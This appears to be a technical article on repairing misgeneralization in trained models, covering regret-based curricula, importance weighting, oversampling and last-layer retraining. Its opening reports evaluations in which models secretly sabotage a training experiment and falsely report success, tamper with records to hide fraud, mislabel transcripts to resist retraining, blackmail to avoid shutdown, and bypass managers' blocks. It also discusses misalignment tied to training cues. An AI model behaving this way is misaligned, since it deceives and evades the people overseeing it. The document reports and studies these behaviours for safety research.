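Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods, scored 0% on the original tests. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere. Most of their experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models, they can't fully explain why the methods work, and other companies may get different results. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

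In July 2026, Lynch and colleagues published the results of a search for new failures. They ran models from six companies in simulated jobs, usually 20 times per model, and described four kinds of misbehaviour.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had to run an AI training experiment it had objected to. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, in one case by replacing the key data with zeros and then reporting success. No Claude model interfered secretly, but Claude Opus 4.6 interfered openly and without permission in 13 runs.

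In a test of whether models would help with fraud, a founder who was closing a company wanted to hide a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Opus 4.6 in 8, Claude Opus 4.8 in 1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

Claude models had to label whether another model had followed its instructions. In each of 18 transcripts, that model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls when the prompt said that "non-compliant" labels would be used to train future models not to refuse in such cases. The rate fell to 3.3% when the prompt said that "compliant" labels would be used for that training instead.

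In a simulated job at Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 believed that the company was publishing a misleading safety result. Managers told it to drop the matter, and software blocked its email to outsiders. It then gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped her word a question for a chat channel shared with researchers at other companies.

The false-label experiment changed only one feature, the stated consequence. The transcripts and correct answers stayed the same, so the consequence must have changed the labels. The experiment also suggested a partial remedy that required no training. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut Claude Mythos Preview's wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, although the model then often declined to give a label.

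We can't rank the models by these rates. Lynch and colleagues looked for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted them against particular models, so a low rate may only mean that they didn't find the version that would make that model fail. But several models with very low blackmail rates still deceived or bypassed the people in charge of them. The motives also differed. In the blackmail test, models often argued that a shutdown would keep them from reaching their goals, while the models that gave false labels were usually defending a refusal they considered right. Teaching a model to reason about ethics may make it readier to act on its own conclusions, but nobody has tested whether that happened here.

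### Do patches stay local?

Some alignment researchers worry that new failures could keep appearing as developers patch old ones. Different training exercises reward different behaviour, so a model benefits from recognizing which kind of exercise it is in. It might come to behave well when an input resembles its training and follow other tendencies when it doesn't. If developers then find a failure and train on it, the model could reduce its loss by changing the tendency, or just by adding the new situation to those it treats as training. In the second case, the model would pass a test of the patch but keep its old behaviour in other unfamiliar situations.

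The researchers who make this argument call it plausible but don't estimate how likely it is. An ordinary surface fix would produce the same pattern if the model didn't recognize training, because it had seen too few kinds of example. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by keeping a request the same and adding or removing a cue that connects it with training.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Conditional misalignment*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws, then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no harmful answers to standard test questions. When a system prompt told it to answer the same questions with a Python string, like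 the code in the first stage, the rate of harmful answers was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. The second stage had removed most of the problem, but what remained was tied to a recognizable feature of the bad data.

Mixing good and bad data in a single stage hid much more of the misalignment. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions and 22.3% of the time with the Python cue. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) also found that misalignment dropped significantly when the researchers rewrote advice-seeking training data as coding tasks, or the reverse, without changing the content.

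A patch made of good examples can worsen the behaviour it is meant to fix. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), fine-tuning four models on aligned examples about privacy, physical safety or gender equality made them behave worse in the area they were trained on. The harm was mostly limited to that area. For example, Llama-3.2-3B misbehaved on 31.2% of privacy tests after training on privacy, compared with 13% after training on physical safety.

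Anthropic's advice data are the best evidence against the strong form of the whack-a-mole argument, which holds that every patch stays local. Training Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of chat about other people's dilemmas cut blackmail, sabotage and framing to about 1% in scenarios built from company emails and tools, which look very different from those chats. That would not have happened if the model had learned to behave well only in conversations that resembled its training. The results are still consistent with the weaker claim that some of the good behaviour depends on cues. The rise from 0% to 7% in Sonnet 4.5 supports that claim, although the cue there was that the scenario looked like a test, which is not quite the same as looking like training.

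An experiment outside Anthropic had less encouraging results for teaching principles. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) taught models a fictional charter with seven rules for choosing trading ships. The models trained on documents about all seven rules, then on worked examples of five. They followed those five rules completely, but so did models that had not trained on the documents. The documents helped with the other two rules, but much less than the worked examples did for the first five. GLM-4.5-Air complied with those two rules 53% of the time with document training and 19% without it. For the smaller Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%.

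The effect of the documents was also fragile. In another version of the experiment, Baines and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 8,192 worked examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. The model then followed the charter 90% of the time when the two conflicted. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%. Both versions of the model described and endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, so asking them about their principles would not have revealed which one usually followed the charter.

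## What share of training the corrective cases need, and how to raise it

In the trading-charter experiment, changing 2% of the examples was enough to change which rule the model usually followed. A patch relies on the same effect to move the model toward the intended rule, so developers need to know how large α, the share of distinguishing cases, has to be. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a result about this share and measure how large it has to be in three maze games.

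### When a small share leaves the proxy rule in place

An agent's policy is its way of choosing actions, and its return is the reward it earns on one level, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Training seldom finds the best policy, but it stops at one whose average return is close to the best possible, say within ε of it. According to Theorem 1 in the paper, if α ≤ ε, at least one policy within that margin pursues the proxy goal on every level.

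The proof is short. On levels where the two goals agree, a policy that pursues the proxy does as well as the best policy. On distinguishing levels, it earns at least 0 and the best policy earns at most 1. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, so

proxy policy's average return ≥ best average return − α.

The same policy can do very badly in deployment. If distinguishing cases make up a share β of the cases there, and the policy loses more than C on each, its average loss is more than β × C.

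Suppose ε is 0.02. If α is 0.01, a proxy policy loses at most 0.01 on average, so it is within the margin however badly it does on distinguishing levels. If α is 0.10, it could lose as much as 0.10, and the theorem no longer applies. A policy that scores 0 on distinguishing levels where the best policy scores 1 would fall outside the margin, but one that loses only 0.15 on each would lose 0.015 overall and stay within it. In general, a proxy policy is within the margin whenever α × d ≤ ε, where d is its average loss on distinguishing levels.

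The theorem shows that a policy that follows an unintended rule can be within the margin, but a policy that follows the intended rule is within it too, and the theorem doesn't predict which one training will produce. Developers also can't look up ε, because it depends on the network, the training method and how long training lasts, so they have to find the necessary share by experiment.

### Thresholds in three mazes

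In all three games, a mouse moves around a 13 × 13 grid with randomly placed walls. The games differ in what earns the reward and what usually goes with it:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, which is normally in the top-left corner. In distinguishing levels, the cheese can be anywhere.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese normally lies on a dish. In distinguishing levels, the two are apart, and the level ends when the mouse reaches either one.
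- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Levels normally have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so it wastes time.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, and also trained some agents without distinguishing levels and others only on them. Under ordinary training, which draws new levels from a fixed mixture throughout, agents learned to follow the proxy goal when α was below a threshold. They still did well on normal levels, but on distinguishing levels they headed for the corner or the dish, or gathered too many keys.

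| Game | Share needed under ordinary training | Distinguishing levels at that share |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | about 10% | about 160,000 |
| Cheese on a Dish | about 1% | about 16,000 |
| Keys and Chests | about 10% | about 310,000 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the study's settings. Training ran for 200 million steps, or 400 million for Keys and Chests, with 256 new levels in every batch of 32,768 steps. That makes about 1.6 million levels, or 3.1 million for Keys and Chests. Since nearly every level was new, a higher share of corrective levels also meant more distinct ones, so these thresholds, like the CoinRun result, don't show which of the two mattered. A developer with 500 corrective examples could reach a share of 10% by repeating them, but these results don't show that this would work.

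The share can also be too high. Agents trained only on distinguishing levels of Keys and Chests did worse on normal levels, which they had never seen.

### Why 2% was enough in CoinRun

The 2% share that greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun is well below the 10% needed in two of the mazes. Langosco and colleagues found that larger shares reduced the failure further, but they tested no share between zero and 2%, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out. The threshold in CoinRun could therefore be well below 2%, though a complete repair may take more than 2%.

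Nobody has shown why the games differ, but another experiment on Cheese on a Dish suggests one reason. The agent's input is a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of object is in the maze. The researchers had included six identical grids for the dish and one for the cheese, to make the dish more prominent. With one grid for each, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares of corrective cases. With extra grids for the dish, ordinary training was much more likely to produce agents that followed the dish. The 1% threshold therefore depends partly on how prominent the proxy is in the input, and a patch against a very obvious cue, such as the word "fire" in a customer's message, may need a larger share than one against a subtle cue.

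Distinguishing cases also have little effect if the proxy rule does almost as well on them as the intended rule. In one of their mazes, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper-right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Even at size 2, the cheese was away from the exact corner in at least half the levels, a far larger share than any threshold in the table. The agents still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large, probably because a mouse that heads for the corner ends up close to the cheese anyway. In that case, d is small even though α is large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried keeping the cheese near the corner in their distinguishing levels, and ordinary training did poorly at every region size.

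CoinRun again needed less correction. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level, and it learned to collect coins anywhere.

### Training for longer

Longer training can make up for a small share, but only to a point. In Cheese on a Dish, with α at 0.001, agents under ordinary training gradually stopped following the dish when training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, much of the problem remained even after 1.5 billion steps.

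A theory of why training passes through simple policies first gives a rough idea of this exchange between share and length. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, studied an idealized learner that weighs a policy's performance against its complexity. If a simple policy does worse by δG on average, and a better policy is more complex by δλ, the learner prefers the simple one until the number of training episodes reaches n*, where

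n* / log n* = δλ / δG.

If the policies differ only on distinguishing levels, δG is proportional to α. Cutting the share to a tenth would then require slightly more than ten times as much training. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained at 0.001 needed more than 200 million steps, so at 0.0001 they would need more than 2 billion. That fits the failure at 1.5 billion steps, but it is a weak test because the researchers ran only three seeds. Also, nobody has proved that real training behaves like the idealized learner.

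Elliott and colleagues trained agents on a version of Cheese in the Corner without inner walls, with corrective shares of 0.4 to 0.7. Even there, the agents first learned to move up and left wherever the cheese was. Many then learned to pass through the cheese if it lay on a shortest route to the corner, and only later went straight to it. They stayed at one stage for a long time, then moved to the next quite suddenly. At a share of 0.6, the researchers' measure of complexity averaged about 28, 126 and 329 in the three stages. An agent can therefore still be following the proxy halfway through training that would eventually correct it, so a lack of early improvement doesn't show that the share is too small.

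### Choosing levels by regret

If developers know what marks distinguishing cases, they can set α directly by generating more of them. Often they don't know this, or the cases are rare and hard to pick out. A curriculum, which changes the mix of training cases as the model learns, can raise the share without anyone identifying the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested curricula based on regret.

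The regret of a policy π on a level θ is the gap between the best possible return and the return the policy gets:

regret(π, θ) = best return on θ − return of π on θ.

Suppose the shortest route to the cheese takes 20 steps. Returns in these games shrink by 0.1% per step, so the best return is about 0.98. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there earns 0, so its regret is 0.98. If walls cut off the cheese, the best return is 0, so the regret is also 0.

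Selecting levels simply by low scores favors those where the cheese is unreachable. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Cheese in the Corner, no agent could solve about 80% of the stored levels for most values of α, compared with about 18% of normal levels. The agents failed to learn even the normal levels. Developers who oversample everything a model gets wrong could have a similar problem, because some of those examples may have wrong labels or no good answer.

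Prioritized level replay uses regret in the following way:

1. The program generates a batch of new levels from the usual mixture. The agent plays them but does not learn from them.
2. The program estimates the agent's regret on each level and keeps the levels with the highest regret in a store of 4,096.
3. In about one round out of three, the program draws levels from the store instead, favouring those with high regret and, to a lesser extent, those it has not used recently. The agent trains on these levels, and the program updates their regret.
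4. As the agent masters a level, its regret falls, and levels that the agent still fails take its place.

An extension called ACCEL also edits levels. After each round of training, it makes 12 random changes to each level just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. It then estimates the regret of each edited level and stores those with high estimates. In the main experiments, no edit could move the cheese, separate it from the dish or change the number of keys and chests. Editing could therefore turn one distinguishing level into many similar ones, but it could not create the first distinguishing level.

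With the extra play, runs on the two cheese games took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 40 for ordinary training, although the agents learned from the same number of steps.

### The guarantee and the results at low shares

Theorem 2 covers an ideal form of these methods, in which the policy is chosen to minimize its regret on whichever mixture of levels is worst for it (the minimax expected regret objective). By the theorem, any policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever mixture of those levels deployment contains.

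The argument relies on the agent seeing the whole level. One policy can then act perfectly on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. This bound doesn't depend on the share α. If the program's choice of levels falls short of the worst mixture by up to η, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η. It also weakens if the agent can't tell apart two levels that call for different actions, since no policy can then act perfectly on both.

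In practice, α still mattered, because prioritized replay can't store a distinguishing level until the generator produces one. But regret-based methods usually needed a much smaller share than ordinary training. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked at 1%, and some worked at lower shares, while ordinary training needed about 10%. In nearly all the experiments, the agents trained on distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them.

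ACCEL with exact regret, calculated by finding the best route through each maze, gave the best results. It remained robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to 0.00001. At that share, the generator would have produced about 16 distinguishing levels in a whole run of Cheese in the Corner. Since the edits never moved the cheese, the agent would have trained on at most about 16 of the 168 positions away from the corner. These estimates come from the settings rather than from counts in the runs, but they suggest that the agent generalized to many positions it had never trained on.

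The kind of edit made a large difference. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits to put the cheese anywhere, ACCEL prevented the failure even with no distinguishing levels in the original mixture. When the last edit reset the cheese to the corner with probability 1 − α, the method did worse than the main version because the resets kept undoing the rare levels it had found. A tool that rewrites failing examples for a patch should therefore keep whatever makes them distinguishing and change everything else.

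### When the estimate of regret is wrong

Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that this is not feasible in complex environments, so practical methods use substitutes. The maze study used the agent's highest return so far on the level, minus its current average return.

This estimate failed in Keys and Chests. An agent rarely does well by chance on a level with only three chests, so the best return it had achieved was far below the maximum possible. This made the estimated regret small, and the program provided too few of the levels the agent needed. ACCEL did worse in this game than both ordinary training and replay without edits, but it succeeded when it used exact regret.

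*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) identifies the same weakness in a similar estimate, which cannot rate a level highly until at least one run has scored well. Its proposed replacement measures how far a run falls below the agent's prediction, so it does not need an earlier success.

The methods also assume, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge, that developers can train on distinguishing cases once they find them and that the reward is correct in those cases. The reward behind ChatGPT's goblins would have violated the second assumption, because a curriculum based on it would have prioritized prompts where the model used fewer creature words than the reward favored.

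### Repair one position at a time

An average score can hide where a repair has worked. For Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 levels with the same walls and starting position but the cheese in a different place in each, then coloured a map of the maze by how well an agent did with the cheese at each position.

Agents trained with larger shares of corrective cases or more advanced methods found the cheese in more positions. Many agents, including some of the better ones, could find it in some parts of the maze but not in others. Each map shows one agent from one seed, so exactly where an agent fails may be due to chance. Still, the maps show that an agent doesn't have to follow either "go to the corner" or "go to the cheese" everywhere. A patch with too small a share of corrective cases may work for only some positions, and a developer who tested only those would think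 it had worked.

### Curricula for language models

Researchers now train language models with similar methods, but usually to raise average scores. In *Frontier Learning* (2026), Faro, Ramesh and colleagues used programs that generate puzzles, mathematics problems and graph problems at adjustable settings. The model tries each problem several times. Regret is 0 if every attempt fails, and otherwise 1 minus the success rate. Training favours settings with high regret, and small changes to those settings produce new ones. On one task, the model scored 71.8 after long training, compared with 33.3 for the baseline.

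This definition is awkward for patches because a question the model always gets wrong has a regret of 0. Of the sums that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly rejected, "Is two+5=7?" would have a regret of about 0.65, but "Is 2+5=7?", which the model got wrong every time, would have a regret of 0. Faro and colleagues chose the definition because their training method compares several answers to the same problem, and the model learns nothing when they are all wrong. Once the model had learned to answer the version with "two", training might reach the version in digits through small changes to that question. Otherwise, developers would probably have to train the model on written examples of the right answer first, until it succeeded at least occasionally.

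Two other methods also aim at overall performance. *Actor-Curator* (2026) chooses training problems to maximize average reward over a fixed collection. If a rare failure affects 0.1% of that collection and rewards lie between 0 and 1, repairing it can add at most 0.001 to the average, which is the same problem as in Theorem 1. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives extra weight to groups of problems that the model finds hard, including rare ones. This raised the chance of at least one correct answer in eight tries by a relative 9% to 13% on models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. But the method groups problems only by how often the model succeeds, so a misgeneralization could share a group with unrelated hard problems.

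Few language-model curriculum studies seem to follow a known rare failure until it disappears. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) works at a fine enough scale to do so, since it updates each problem's priority based on the model's recent success on it. The closest measurement is from board games. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) stores positions in which a game-playing program made serious mistakes, returns to them during training and tracks the regret on some of them. In one example, the program learned the right strategy and stopped making the mistake, but it had practised those positions, so the fix may not carry over to others.

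Any curriculum that concentrates on failures may also displace ordinary examples, as probably happened in the sorting networks. *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains a model to operate computer applications, limits this by reserving part of each round for the usual mix of tasks. The rest goes to applications where the model has done poorly in recent attempts. Applications with many technical errors don't count as weak, and if there is too little evidence, the whole round uses the usual mix. Because the method measures weakness for whole groups of applications, it would probably not add training for a rare failure in an application that the model otherwise handles well.

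## What repeating or reweighting a few failures can do

Curricula such as ACCEL raise the share of distinguishing cases by finding or making new ones. Reusing reported failures is easier, so developers who have only a handful sometimes show the model the same ones many times (oversampling) or multiply the loss on each one by a large factor (importance weighting). Both methods raise α but leave the number of distinct examples unchanged.

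### The arithmetic of weights

Importance weighting comes from importance sampling, a statistical method for working out an average under one distribution from examples drawn from another. Let q(x) be the probability of example x in the existing training data, p(x) its probability in the mixture the developers want, and f(x) the model's loss on it. Then

average loss under p = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x).

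The last expression is an average under q, with each loss weighted by p(x)/q(x). Developers can therefore train on the data they have as if it came in the proportions they want.

The identity holds only if q(x) is above zero wherever p(x) f(x) is not zero, as Owen (2018) states in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*. If the message sorter's training data contain no reports of electric shocks, there are none to reweight. Owen suggests oversampling each way "that we know of" in which a system can fail.

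Statisticians usually apply the method by drawing many new cases from a rare but important region, then giving those cases small weights to correct for the oversampling. Developers who reweight a fixed set of failures draw no new cases and instead give very large weights to a few old ones.

Suppose the sorter has 100,000 training messages, of which 20 are corrected failures, and the developers want those 20 to make up 10% of the total weight. If ordinary messages keep a weight of 1, the weight w on each failure has to satisfy

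20w / (20w + 99,980) = 0.10,

which gives a w of about 555.

Uneven weights make an average noisier, because it depends heavily on a few examples. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

Here the weights add up to about 111,089 and their squares to about 6.27 million, so the effective sample size is about 1,970. The weighted average is roughly as noisy as an average over 1,970 equally weighted messages from the desired mixture. Larger shares reduce it quickly:

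| Failures' share of the weight | Weight on each failure | Effective sample size | Distinct failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (unweighted) | 1 | 100,000 | 20 |
| 1% | 50 | 67,600 | 20 |
| 10% | 555 | 1,970 | 20 |
| 50% | 4,999 | 80 | 20 |

An effective sample size of 1,970 describes the whole mixture, and any estimate about the failures alone still rests on only 20 cases. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, criticize the formula for ignoring both the examples themselves and the quantity being averaged. The same weighted examples can estimate one quantity well and another very badly.

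They also point out that the formula doesn't account for copies. If the developers paste each failure into the file 555 times instead of weighting it, every line has a weight of 1 and the formula gives 111,080, even though the training objective is almost exactly the same. Anyone using the measure on a patch should merge duplicates first.

### Why weights can fade during training

Weighting some training examples more heavily than others clearly affects a model that is too simple to fit them all. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of fitting a linear model to data from a more complicated curve. The model has to make errors somewhere, and the weights influence where. A large network can often fit every training example, so it doesn't have to sacrifice one to get another right.

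*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) works out what happens next in the simple case of a linear classifier, which divides two classes with a flat boundary. The classifier is trained by gradient descent, the standard method of lowering the loss in small steps. An example's margin, z, is the classifier's score for the correct answer, which is positive when the classifier gets the example right. The usual loss is log(1 + e^−z), which is close to e^−z when z is large.

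If some boundary classifies every example correctly, the classifier can always lower its loss by scaling up its parameters, so they grow without limit. The examples nearest the boundary soon account for almost all the remaining loss. Soudry and colleagues proved that the boundary then approaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one with the widest gap between the two classes.

Weights don't change where that boundary is. As Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies of a point don't move the widest gap. Oversampling therefore doesn't move the boundary either.

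A weight of 555 has the same effect as lowering an example's margin by 6.3, since 555 × e^−z equals e^−(z − 6.3). This matters a great deal when margins are around 1 or 2, but it matters less as training continues, because the margins keep growing while the 6.3 stays fixed.

But the smallest margins in the theorem grow slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. After a million steps they would be around 14, and 6.3 would still be a large part of that. The theory alone doesn't show that weights stop mattering within a realistic training run. It also covers only linear classifiers, and Soudry and colleagues note that other training methods, such as the popular Adam, can lead to a different boundary.

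### What happened in real networks

Byrd and Lipton tested this on practical networks. They trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, weighting the examples from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weighting strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they found no clear relationship between the weighting and that number.

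Models trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, while models trained with the same weights but different random seeds agreed on 78%. The comparison is rough because the first figure comes from majority votes over nine seeds, which removes some noise. But the choice of weights seems to have mattered about as little as the seed. The result also held with 5% of the training images mislabelled, and with Adam as the optimizer.

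Their language experiment is closer to a patch. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize whether two sentences meant the same thing. The weights eventually lost their effect here too, but the most extreme ones took more than 100 passes through the training data to do so. People normally fine-tune BERT for three or four passes. A developer who weighted the examples in a patch and trained for the usual time would therefore probably see an effect, and might see it shrink if training continued.

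Stopping training early is one way to keep the effect of reweighting. Another is L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters and so keeps the margins from growing indefinitely. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. This makes sense because dropout doesn't penalize large parameters.

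The effect of a weight of 555 depends on when training stops or how strong the penalty is, and neither setting has an obvious connection to the share the developers wanted. Network design can also matter. In one experiment, a network with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, still responded to the weights after 1,000 passes, and the researchers were unsure why.

Wang and colleagues argue that weighting can work in large networks and that the usual loss causes its failure. They replaced that loss with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/z for a large margin z. Under the 1/z loss, a weight of 555 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 555, so its influence stays in proportion however large the margins become. They proved that a linear classifier trained this way tends toward a boundary that depends on the weights.

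In their tests on image networks trained until they fitted every example, the new loss with weights improved test accuracy by up to 9% over the weighted standard loss. Stopping training early also improved accuracy with the standard loss, and would be easier to try first. In the setting their theory covers, the best weight was about the cube of the imbalance, so data with ten common examples for each rare one would need a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10.

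### Memorizing the exceptions

A fading weight can do harm when the network hasn't learned the intended rule. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that large networks often memorize the rare examples instead. They trained networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1% of the photographs show blond men, so gender works as a proxy for hair colour. They weighted the data so that each combination of gender and hair colour counted equally.

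The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of new images in its worst group. Larger networks fitted all the training images, including the blond men, and their average accuracy improved, but their error in the worst group rose above 60%.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by comparing how many examples a model has to memorize under each rule. Suppose the message sorter detects alarm words perfectly but misjudges whether a message describes a hazard in 1% of cases. To fit all 100,000 messages, it has to memorize the 20 corrected failures if it uses the alarm-word rule, or 1,000 messages if it uses the intended rule. Memorizing more examples takes larger parameters, and training favours solutions with small ones. Weighting the failures doesn't change how many examples the sorter has to memorize under either rule, so it still learns the alarm-word rule plus 20 exceptions.

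In simulations, this happened only if the rare groups were rare enough and the proxy was easy enough to read compared with the intended feature. When the groups were equal in size, larger models did better on the worst group, so the finding is not a reason to prefer small models in general.

Discarding ordinary data does change the number of exceptions. If the developers keep only 180 of the ordinary messages along with the 20 failures, the alarm-word rule still has 20 exceptions, but the intended rule now has about 2. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues randomly discarded photographs until all the groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on what was left had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best weighted network, and its average error was about the same.

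### Choosing between weights, copies and deletion

Weighting and copying give the same average loss, but they can still affect training differently because networks usually learn from small random batches. In batches of 100 messages, one of the sorter's 20 failures would appear about once every 50 batches, with 555 times the normal weight. If the failures were instead copied until they made up 10% of the data, each batch would contain about ten of them at normal weight. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* that the two methods are equivalent when every step uses all the data, but differ with random batches because step sizes vary more with weighting.

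When a few languages make up most of the training data, one way to train on the rarer ones is to repeat them heavily at first, which speeds up learning, then reduce the repetition to prevent overfitting. A developer could repeat failures on the same schedule, although even a language with little data offers far more variety than 20 messages.

Discarding data has the strongest effect on which rule a large network follows. When Byrd and Lipton removed images from one class, the network's predictions shifted toward the other, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't shift them back. But a model trained from scratch on only 200 customer messages would learn very little about customer mail, and losing ordinary examples probably harmed the sorting networks too. It makes more sense to train on all the data first and discard examples only for a short final stage.

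### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used such a final stage to repair image networks. The early layers of an image network turn a picture into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer multiplies each feature by a parameter and adds up the results. The researchers trained the network normally on all the data, discarded its last layer, and trained a new one on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group.

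Their main example was Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which water birds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. About 500 balanced images were enough to raise accuracy in the worst group from 74.9% to 92.9%. The method also worked on text, though less well:

| Data | Intended feature | Proxy | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
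| Waterbirds | type of bird | background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | hair colour | gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | how two sentences relate | words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | whether a comment is toxic | mentions of a group, such as a religion | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

So few images were enough because the network could already recognize the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network only on pictures in which bird and background matched. It got 38.4% right in the worst group, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The last layer had been giving the background too much influence.

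The repair was much weaker when the network hadn't learned the necessary features. Without pretraining on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the same method reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, whose roughly 4,800 images were too few to learn good features from. On CelebA, it reached 85.0% without pretraining. A developer can test for missing features with little compute by retraining the last layer on a few hundred balanced examples. If that works, the model probably has the features it needs. If it fails, putting more weight on the same examples is unlikely to supply them.

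Keeping some failures out of the main training can also make them more useful for retraining the last layer. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on CelebA photographs already used in the main training, worst-group accuracy was 80.7%. It rose to 89.0% when they left the blond men out of the main training and used them only to retrain the last layer. A network's features for photographs it has already fitted can differ from its features for new ones, so a last layer retrained on the fitted photographs is less suited to new photographs.

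Even a small last layer can overfit. The Waterbirds network had 2,048 features and only about 500 images for retraining, so the researchers added a penalty that pushed the layer's weights on most features toward zero. Without the penalty, accuracy was 87.7%. They also averaged ten versions of the layer, each trained on a different balanced subset, to use more of the data while keeping it balanced.

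The method can also leave a network relying heavily on a proxy. Image networks often classify objects by texture, so Kirichenko and colleagues retrained a last layer on pictures with the original textures removed. Among images whose shape and texture conflicted, the proportion that the network classified by shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training a whole network on the texture-removed pictures had raised it to 81.4%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried last-layer retraining on medical data and concluded that it can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to proxies.

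### What has held up in language models

These experiments mostly used image classifiers that are small by current standards, but the theory behind them has lasted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, presents the maximum-margin result as a standard example. The finding that reweighting acts mainly early in training has also held up, and *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models it mathematically. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), extra weight on hard examples helped a small GPT-2 language model most when applied only for the first 2,000 training steps. Applying it longer reduced the benefit or even slowed training.

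Weighting can still affect large models. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls it one of the most prominent tools for improving training data, and developers often use it to balance whole domains of text. Fine-tuning usually ends long before the point where Byrd and Lipton saw its effect disappear.

Whether weighting helps depends on how the weights are calculated and applied. In *Filter-then-Weight* (2026), weights calculated from raw gradients (the directions in which each example pushes the model) gave worse results than selecting examples without weighting them. The weights helped once the calculation accounted for how the training algorithm rescales those gradients. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) reports that weighting whole answers worked better than weighting individual tokens, because with token weights the model had trouble learning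 the new mathematics task. The paper's method puts extra weight on easy examples to protect existing abilities, whereas a patch puts extra weight on failures.

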